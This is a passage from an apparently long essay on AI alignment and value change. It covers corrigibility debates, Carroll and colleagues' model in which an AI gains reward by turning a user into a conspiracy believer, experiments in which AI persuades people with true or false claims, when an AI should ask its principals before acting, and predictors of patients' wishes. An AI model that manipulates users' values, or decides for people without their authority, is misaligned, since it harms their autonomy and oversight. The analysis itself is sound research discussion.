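and the total shift levels off at b/λ. If λ is 0.05, perhaps because the directors regularly read supplier files that the AI hasn't selected or summarised, the figure settles at 10% instead of falling to 1.6%. But suppose the reports were accurate and the directors had good reasons to lower their figure. The same pull would hold them at 10% then too, so designers can't choose its strength without some view about which changes are improvements.

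Dai also worried that users may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the result will depend largely on what the AI tends to do. The billionaire who wants to learn about charity is in this position. Christiano accepted that corrigibility alone doesn't solve these problems.

Christiano questioned whether AI would be worse in this respect than other causes of change. Over the last few centuries, people took up different kinds of jobs, governments made schooling compulsory, family ties weakened and religious belief declined. He found it plausible that these changes had altered people's values in ways they hadn't endorsed, and had done so more than AI will. He saw no principled reason to expect the earlier changes to be good and those caused by AI to be bad. He expected both to be good on average, except that people lose the chance to let their values change in the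 way they would most endorse.

Dai expected AI systems to eventually carry all or most communication between people, which would give them more influence than any earlier communications technology. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than historical ones, but added that an aligned AI would also try to limit the disruption.

The historical comparison shows that people's values were already changing before AI, but AI could change them faster. Compulsory schooling took generations to change people, and countries did it differently, so critics could compare the results. If a few AI systems advise everyone at once, a bias in their arguments could reach most people before anyone can compare those people with an unaffected group.

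### A model of rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the choice between the original and the current person into mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. In each step the AI is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores the move. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges the AI. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's action can change θ as well as s:

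chance of the next situation = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same action can now be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another. If no plan is best by every version the person could become, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do. Someone has to choose whose scores count. Three simple choices for an AI that acts for H steps are

real-time reward = sum of R(θₜ), the score from the person at each step

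initial reward = sum of R(θ₀), the score from the person at the start

final reward = sum of R(θ_H), the score from the person at the end.

In their example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he becomes a believer and +100 afterwards. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table compares the AI's options over three steps, assuming that doing nothing is worth 0.

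| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Makes him a believer |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 0 | Makes him a believer |

Using Bob's initial scores looks best here, but only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the same rule would have the AI keep him one, and if he later lost interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in against his new wishes. The rule can also make someone miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that counts only his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10.

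Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that qualify, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob and Derek from anything that any version of them would consider harm. But when those versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies, as in Bob's case. A charity adviser that followed this rule might never be able to advise anyone.

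They compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. One scores each step by the values the person would have had without the AI. This lets people change naturally, but the AI can no longer help them develop better values than they would have on their own, and it would still push Derek into poetry. Another uses a single set of values that designers consider correct, as coherent extrapolated volition does, and the designers have to defend that choice.

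Limiting how far ahead the AI plans is only a partial remedy. In a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, an AI that maximises real-time reward will provably influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person gives higher average scores. Suppose a change loses the AI 100 points once and gains it 1 point in every later step. It recovers the loss after 100 steps, which the purchasing AI takes in just over four days. A shorter plan removes that incentive but can create others. For example, an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it doesn't count the trust it loses later.

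Recommendation systems that learn from clicks come close to the definition of real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to final reward, since people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples to prove that each definition can fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. In their model, the AI already knows every version of the person and how its actions lead from one to another. This makes the result more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn human values first, because even complete knowledge of what each version of Bob wants doesn't settle which one to serve. The scores don't settle it either, because the same scores could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and is later glad of them, and many people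 would then want the AI to go ahead.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends who are changing without a theory of how to do it. They suggest that later models should let people score the changes themselves, so that Bob could object to becoming a believer as well as to the videos. That would bring the model closer to Christiano's test, in which people judge how an AI influences them.

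### Limits on how far values may change

Another forum contributor considered much longer periods, over which AI might help people alter their own genes and brains. An AI that serves human values while also changing them is guided by something that its own actions alter. Most people might approve of each change, yet their eventual values could have almost nothing in common with their original ones. The contributor's personal guess, not based on a model, was that something like this has a roughly 50% chance of happening.

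The obvious remedies all have problems. An AI can't simply avoid affecting people's values, since even chess programs have changed how people think about chess. Designers could have the AI use the values people held just before advanced AI arrived, but those people would have had only naive views about technologies they had never used. Designers could also average people's values over many years, but this only slows the drift in values.

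The contributor tentatively proposes that the AI should ignore changes in values that it or anyone else produced by deceiving, terrorising, addicting or otherwise damaging people. Where people's values leave several options open, it would prefer those that keep the risk of extinction very low and suit evolved human instincts, such as a liking for gardens and happy children. Changes to inherited values would count only if the changed people could still survive and compete using stone-age technology, and values that depend on brain implants wouldn't count at all.

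Under this rule, genetic engineers could alter people so that they dehumanise only enemies who have dehumanised others first. If the change worked as intended, the altered people could compete with people without the change, so their new values would count. If engineers simply removed the genes behind psychopathy, assuming such genes exist, psychopaths could evolve again and exploit everyone else. The AI would therefore have to keep giving weight to what psychopaths would have wanted, even after none were left. The contributor called this inconvenient but accepted it.

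This limit would at least stop values from drifting indefinitely, as λ does in the calculation above. But evolutionary fitness is a strange test of a moral change, since greater cruelty might pass it and greater concern for distant strangers might fail. Designers would also have to build the limit permanently into the AI's goal, so later generations couldn't remove it even with good reason. The contributor acknowledged being unsure whether this was right.

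One commenter thought the whole problem rested on confusing people's ultimate values with their views about how to pursue them. When people learn that a group they despised is much like them, they change those views, which is good. The commenter argued that a change in ultimate values is almost always bad, so a sufficiently capable AI should lock those values in as soon as it can. The contributor replied that people often can't tell which of their values are ultimate, and that human values didn't evolve with that division. A director who now cares less about the valve maker's machinists may not know whether this comes from learning something about their prospects or from simply no longer caring.

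### How far AI systems shift opinions now

Persuasion experiments offer some evidence of how easily AI can change what people tell it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into or out of conspiracy theories, and changed their moral stances. The paper's own four experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

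In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy. They then chatted with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation took 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
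|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

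The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the more claims a group of persuaders made, the more opinions they changed. False claims worked about as well as true ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. This casts some doubt on Christiano's test, which relies partly on users noticing when an AI's answers don't add up. But these participants weren't trying to work out their partner's intentions, so Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test his proposal directly.

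Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments answered the researchers' questions again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

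These results concern opinions about ten policies and one small gift, not lasting values. Someone who learns a new fact can change their mind about a policy without changing what they care about. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade people, so the experiments don't show how much an AI would influence its users while trying only to help them. Each result also comes from a brief encounter, whereas the directors read the purchasing AI's reports every week. If the 1.9-point shift that remained after one conversation were repeated in full each time, ten conversations on the same subject would leave a shift of 19 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

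A temporary effect can still do permanent harm if someone makes an irreversible decision before the effect fades. The billionaire only needs to stay persuaded until he signs his will. A board could guard against this by waiting a few weeks between the AI's presentation and an irreversible vote, if the valve maker can stay open that long.

Another option, suggested by a participant in a forum discussion of corrigibility, is to restrict the AI's abilities so that it is less persuasive. The original poster thought this was a good way to reduce manipulation, but found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible without also being extraordinarily persuasive.

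Hackenburg and colleagues found that the speed and length of an AI's messages strongly affected how persuasive it was, at least with the AI systems they tested. When they made the AI write messages of about 50 words and take a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. A purchasing AI that briefed the directors at this pace would give them more time to think about each claim, but it might still be as persuasive as an elite debater who had spent weeks preparing.

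## Decisions that matter in themselves

If the directors wait a few weeks before an irreversible vote, the effect of a persuasive briefing has time to wear off. Waiting also leaves the vote with them, and they may want that even if the AI already knows how they would vote. Whether they have a good reason to want it depends on why the decision matters. A choice can determine much of what happens afterwards, as the choice of a constitution does. Its worth can depend on a particular person making it, as with a patient's consent to an operation. Or it can change the values by which people later judge it, as having a child often does.

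### Choices that fix much of the future

A decision can be momentous even when the world changes slowly. For example, drafters can spend years on a constitution that then binds people for centuries. Armstrong describes an AI that faces such a decision because it knows its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy. In another of his cases, an AI builds a universal constructor, a machine that can make almost anything, to copy a strawberry, and must then decide who may use the machine.

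If the AI hands the constructor to its owner, that person may be able to outproduce every factory on Earth. If it lets everyone use the machine, somebody may build weapons. Dismantling it would deprive people of whatever good it could have made, and leaving it switched on in an empty laboratory would let the first person to walk in take control of it. Each of these options could have large effects, so trying to have as little effect as possible doesn't help the AI choose between them.

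Shah would have the AI explain the options truthfully and ask people what they want. This is a strong answer when there is time, because the stakes justify a long wait. If deploying the wrong design would do $10 billion of harm, an AI that is 99.9% sure what people want still has an expected loss of $10 million if it acts alone. People also can't test its prediction the way the board tests predictions about valves, because the first such design won't be deployed 300 times.

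It is less clear that people could give a useful answer. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that people would find it hard to instruct a superintelligent AI sensibly, even if it obeyed them. The directors can compare two valve makers, but they may have no idea what they want from a world no one has seen.

Another participant in Armstrong's thread suggested how the AI might ask people for guidance. The AI would take only actions that bore almost no resemblance to a list of bad ones, such as causing destruction or doing something its supervisor wouldn't like, and would otherwise do nothing. Suppose it wants to stop global warming and finds a plan that would work but would also put the world in an unfamiliar state. It can press a button that sends people a large amount of data about the plan. They inspect the data and decide whether to change the AI's motives so that it may go ahead.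 The AI chooses when to press the button but doesn't control what the data contains, so it can't word the question to get the answer it wants.

Someone objected that an AI searching for plans that pass a handwritten list will find some that violate a rule nobody wrote down. The proposal also depends on people having time to read the data.

Suppose they don't. One design will launch on Friday unless the AI steps in to favour the other, and people can't give a considered answer for a month. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that they would prefer the other design, and launching the wrong one would mean a loss of 100 for them. The expected loss is 60 if the AI does nothing and 40 if it steps in, so Shah's rule for emergencies, which is to act on the best guess, beats waiting. But the AI could have avoided nearly all of that loss by asking a month earlier, even after counting a loss of 1 for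 asking.

In Armstrong's case the AI knows beforehand that its own actions will settle the matter. It can usually stop and ask before the question becomes urgent, and designers could require it to look ahead for such questions. Stopping to ask doesn't help if a rival will launch the first design anyway. The AI then has to guess, and if it already knew enough about people's values to be 90% sure instead of 60%, its average loss would fall from 40 to 10. High stakes therefore favour asking while there is time and learning in advance when there may not be.

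Shah later added that laws, regulations and norms could deal with some hard cases. This seems right for the constructor, because a legislature has a much better claim than an AI to decide who may use it. A law passed beforehand would also give the AI an immediate answer. Dai doubted that governments would act in time. He thought they could have contained COVID at very low cost by stockpiling reusable high-filtration masks, posting them to everyone when the pandemic began and requiring people to wear them. If governments didn't prepare for a pandemic that experts had warned about for years, they may not legislate for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

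### Choices that belong to a particular person

A surgeon who sedates a patient and operates without asking wrongs her, even if a perfectly accurate program predicted that she would consent. Similarly, an exact forecast of a vote doesn't put anyone in office, and people aren't bound by promises they would have made if asked. Armstrong's valet can't sign his employer's will, even if he knows every line his employer is about to write.

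The argument behind these examples runs as follows:

1. Some acts change what people are allowed to do or what they owe each other. Consent permits an operation, and a promise creates a duty.
2. These acts have that effect only if the right person performs them.
3. Correctly predicting that someone would perform an act is different from that person performing it.
4. Even a perfect prediction therefore can't replace the act.

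The second step is questionable. Doctors rely on predicted consent when they operate on unconscious accident victims because they can't ask them. That doesn't excuse the surgeon for ignoring the woman in the waiting room, who can be asked.

A better objection is that the wish to decide for oneself is a preference like any other, so an AI that understands people could predict it too. The AI could learn that the patient wants the surgeon to ask her, and that the directors want to vote on closing a factory but not on buying paper clips. It would then wait whenever people wanted to decide for themselves.

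The ask-or-act rule can include such a wish. Let s be what it is worth to someone to make the decision themselves, whatever they decide. The AI should then act without asking only if

(1 − p)L + s < c.

For a perfect predictor, p = 1 and the first term is zero, but the AI should still wait whenever s is greater than c. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it then still has a reason to defer when it has nothing left to learn.

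The cost of delay can still outweigh this reason for waiting. Suppose it is worth 50 to the directors to choose a new supplier themselves. The AI will wait for them while delay costs 10, but if competition raises the cost to 60, it will choose without them. The directors care as much as before about making the choice, but they lose it because the market has become faster. Many people would accept this for suppliers, but hardly anyone would accept a surgeon skipping the question because operating time had become more expensive.

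Designers could imitate a right like the patient's by making s enormous, but then s would no longer measure how much she cares. Even if she puts almost no value on signing a consent form, the surgeon must still ask her or get her actual permission not to ask. Other people can also have a stake in who decides. If an election were conducted by prediction, losing candidates couldn't watch officials recount the ballots, so they would have less reason to accept the result, even if no voter minded staying at home.

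How the AI learns that someone doesn't want to be asked also matters. If it predicts that they would be happy for it to act on its predictions, it has predicted both their consent to the decision and their permission to decide without asking. At some point a person has to give that authority, as the directors did when they handed their purchasing to the AI, and as people do when they sign a power of attorney.

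An AI that followed the objection would usually wait when it should. It would go wrong where delay does a lot of harm, where the person cares little about a right, or where the AI infers permission that nobody gave. *What Will Remain for People to Do* draws a related distinction when it considers what paid work people would have if AI were better at everything. People may simply prefer that some tasks be done without automation, while for others they believe that a human has to exercise moral judgement. A diner who likes handmade noodles may switch to machine-made ones if the price doubles, but a defendant who thinks a human should pass sentence is unlikely to accept a machine because it is cheaper.

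### A novel already written

A commenter on one of Shah's posts about value learning worried about what he called "moral unemployment". If a superintelligent AI did all the hard work of analysing what he should want, it would take away the last pleasant duty he might have. He imagined a robot that knows his deepest desire before he does. He would have discovered, after much suffering, that he longed to write a novel, but the robot tells him first and adds that it has already written the best one he could have written.

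Part of this is an ordinary mistake about values. The man longed to write a novel, and the robot treated this as a wish to own one. A robot that understood him better would have left the writing to him and perhaps offered to comment on his drafts.

But he would also have lost the search that led him to the desire, and it is harder to say what a better robot should do about that. If it stays silent, he may waste ten years on work he doesn't care about, but if it tells him his deepest desire, he can never discover it for himself. It could first ask whether he wants to know, but then he would know there is something to tell. It is odd for an AI to consult his preference about how he learns what he wants, because he may not form that preference until it is too late to honour it.

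In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman asks the wider question of what would give life meaning if AI did everything better than people do. The purchasing board has a mild form of this problem. If the AI can always correctly predict what the directors would conclude, they may stop debating what the company is for, even though some of them joined the board to take part in that debate.

### Choices that change the person who makes them

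The robot in that example was right about a desire the man was going to discover. Other choices help create the desire. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you become one too. She thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they couldn't have learned any other way and can change what they care about most.

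People often choose by imagining each possible life and asking how much they would like it. Paul argues that they can't do this for such choices, because they can't know what the new life would be like and living it may change their preferences. She suggests that they could instead choose based on whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

An AI can't solve this problem just by predicting how satisfied someone will be later. It could use records of millions of parents to predict how satisfied a particular woman would be after having a child, but that wouldn't be enough to settle whether she should have one. Shah wanted an AI to avoid mistakes such as injecting someone with heroin because it predicted that they would then want more. The vampires are also pleased with their transformation. To tell a good transformation from a bad one, the AI needs a standard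 that doesn't come only from the person afterwards, and the woman may not have one beforehand that covers the case.

A good enough predictor might know whether a woman will choose to have a child and how she will feel in ten years. But there may be no fact beforehand about which life is better by her own values, since she has one set of values now and would have another later. An AI could therefore predict her choice perfectly and still not know what would be good for her.

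Ruth Chang, another philosopher, gives a different reason why such a fact might be missing. She argues that two options can be comparable without either being better and without their being equal, and she calls such options "on a par". Suppose a graduate can't decide between law and philosophy, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, an extra $500 a year in law should make law the better choice. Usually it doesn't, and the graduate is still torn. In *Hard Choices* (2017) and other work, Chang argues that people can then commit themselves to one option, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to prefer it.

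If she is right, more data about the graduate won't reveal which career is better for them. An AI could still predict that they would commit to philosophy, but if it enrolled them because of that prediction, they would not have made the commitment that was supposed to make philosophy the right choice. Tossing a coin, as Shah suggested for cases where the answer depends on how the AI asks, has the same problem unless the graduate then commits to the result.

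Other philosophers think that "better" is vague in these cases, or that one career is better and the graduate doesn't know which. If the graduate lacks information, an AI that has learned their values well could tell them which career is better. If the options are on a par, the AI can describe them and rule out worse ones, but it has to leave the final choice to the graduate. Nobody has a test that reliably separates the two situations, and an AI that always assumes one option is better will sometimes make up an answer.

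Companies also face choices like this. Suppose the founders of the manufacturer are retiring, and the directors can either sell to a larger competitor or turn the company over to its workers. Each option would bring in owners with a different idea of success. The purchasing AI might predict that the directors would choose the workers, but the directors haven't yet made that decision and would have to carry it out.

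When a decision matters in itself, the AI has an unusual reason to ask people. They have to make up their minds, rather than report what they already want. The AI needs to give them time and accurate information without deciding for them.

An AI can also rely too much on asking its user. Dai imagined a user who wants his AI to make him more faithful to a religion or a cause, so that his present values become permanent. Shah thought the AI could help, perhaps after warning him of the risks. Dai replied that this might make sense if people couldn't be mistaken about morality, but that nobody should be so certain of that. Shah's position didn't depend on that view, because he thought it wouldn't be terrible if a few people locked in bad values, provided the vast majority didn't.

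Dai feared that many would, because people gain status in some groups by showing loyalty. Once a few members had made their faith unshakeable and won admiration for it, others might copy them. Shah expected people to use AI in such contests but doubted that most would give up the ability to change their minds, because the causes that bring status change over time and someone who had fixed his values would soon be at a disadvantage. This is plausible for people who want to be admired generally, but less so for members of a closed group that punishes anyone who changes. The user's request differs from an ordinary hard choice because it would remove his ability to reconsider. An AI could at least help him in a way that left him able to reconsider in a year.

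### Predicting what patients would want

People in medicine have been debating a practical version of these questions. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors often ask relatives to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

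Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid for such cases, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and their formal proposal to 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age, education and religion. If most young women with S's background wouldn't want a feeding tube, the program would predict that S wouldn't either. Her family and doctors would take the prediction into account when they decided.

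Earp and his co-authors, including Rid and Wendler, suggest a more personal version. They would further train a language model on material by or about S, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how much she would want her family to decide, and how sure she would be about each. It might predict that S would want to stay on the feeding tube even if most women like her wouldn't.

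### How accurate relatives and models are

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, most studies ask people while they are well what they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask a relative to guess their answer. One review covered 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 151 situations, nearly all about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

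Relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrong. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which they were right 63% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 97% depending on the situation, and another in which they averaged 67%. In the second study, relatives who had already discussed the patient's wishes did considerably better. Asking people in advance therefore seems to help, even when someone else has to make the final decision.

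The first predictor built with machine learning does about as well. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Their best average accuracy was 70.6%, which they describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the personalised predictor, partly because a language model might reproduce common opinions instead of the patient's own.

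Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026) hope that a model based on long interviews could predict patients' choices with about 85% accuracy, far better than most relatives do. They take this figure from Park and colleagues' study of simulated Americans, but the simulations matched only about 69% of people's actual answers. The 69% isn't directly comparable with a relative's guess about whether a patient would want a ventilator, because the survey questions often had more than two possible answers. Still, the study doesn't show that a model would be right 85% of the time.

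People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at 60% to 80%, and argues that nobody could validate a predictor beyond the limit this sets. As with survey answers, the limit can be somewhat higher than the reliability figure. If people varied at random around a usual yes-or-no answer and gave the same answer when asked again 70% of the time, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 82% of the time.

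That calculation doesn't apply if people change their minds for good. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Some may have learned what an illness was like by having it, which would make this partly the problem Paul describes. A healthy person answering questions about life on a ventilator has never experienced it.

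### What patients and relatives say they want

Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, observe that many patients never complete an advance directive, a document that sets out their wishes in case they become unable to decide. Those who do often just name a family member to make the decisions, without specifying the treatment they want.

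People seem less attached to the family's role when they learn how often relatives guess wrong. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after hearing this. Some patients also want to spare their relatives the distress of a life-or-death decision.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that relatives, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had tried to do what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Some interviewees feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny people expensive care. The study is small, but it shows that an accurate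 prediction wouldn't settle who should make the final decision.

### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Critics of the original predictor say that even an accurate prediction could fail to respect the patient's autonomy, or right to run their own life. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes their objection that the decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with traits such as race, age or income. S might agree with most women of her age about feeding tubes but still object to doctors using her age as the reason.

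The personalised version partly answers this, because it would draw on what S herself wrote and chose. Critics reply that a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues (2024) point out that doctors don't require relatives to appreciate a patient's reasons either. If S's husband correctly reported that she had told him shortly before she collapsed that she rejected such treatment, nobody would disregard him just because he didn't understand why. A model could also give people evidence to examine, such as an old email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father who had lost his speech after a stroke.

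Some patients may object to the method itself, such as having a model read their social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that patients could refuse a predictor or exclude some of their data. This is the earlier point about preferences over process, and it works best while patients can still state those preferences. The paper leaves open what doctors should do for a patient who never gave permission.

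A predictor could aim to match either the choices a person would make or the person's deeper values. Imagine a patient who wants to live but is so afraid of needles that he would refuse an injection he needs. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that the predictor should follow his deeper values and recommend the injection. That seems humane, but it makes accuracy hard to measure. If the test compares predictions with the choices people say they would make, a model that recommends the injection scores worse than one that predicts his refusal. The designers also have to decide which of his choices express his values and which are mistakes, and they can't do this from his behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows.

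Earp and colleagues' best argument is that nobody can ask the patient. Every method of deciding for S is a guess, so a program's prediction may be worth considering if it is as accurate as her parents' guess, and even more so if she has no relatives. Earp and colleagues want the program to supplement human judgement and expect relatives and doctors to remain responsible for the decision.

This argument doesn't apply to a person who is merely slow to answer. The purchasing AI's directors are awake and will meet on Monday. A predictor as good as S's husband would be useful to them, but it wouldn't give the AI the same excuse to act without them. In an emergency that ends before Monday, the directors are briefly in S's position, and the AI may have to guess. Unlike S, they can tell the AI afterwards that it guessed wrong, though by then it may be too late to reverse the decision.

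One proposal in the medical debate would keep much of a predictor's speed while leaving the decision to the person. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed using a personalised predictor to draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. The patient would correct and approve the draft, so doctors would later follow instructions the patient had actually given. The purchasing AI could likewise draft the board's instructions for emergencies, such as which supplier to save if two are about to fail and there is time to help only one. The directors would debate the draft, change it and vote on it. Such instructions help only in emergencies that someone foresaw, and the directors would have to revise them whenever their views changed.
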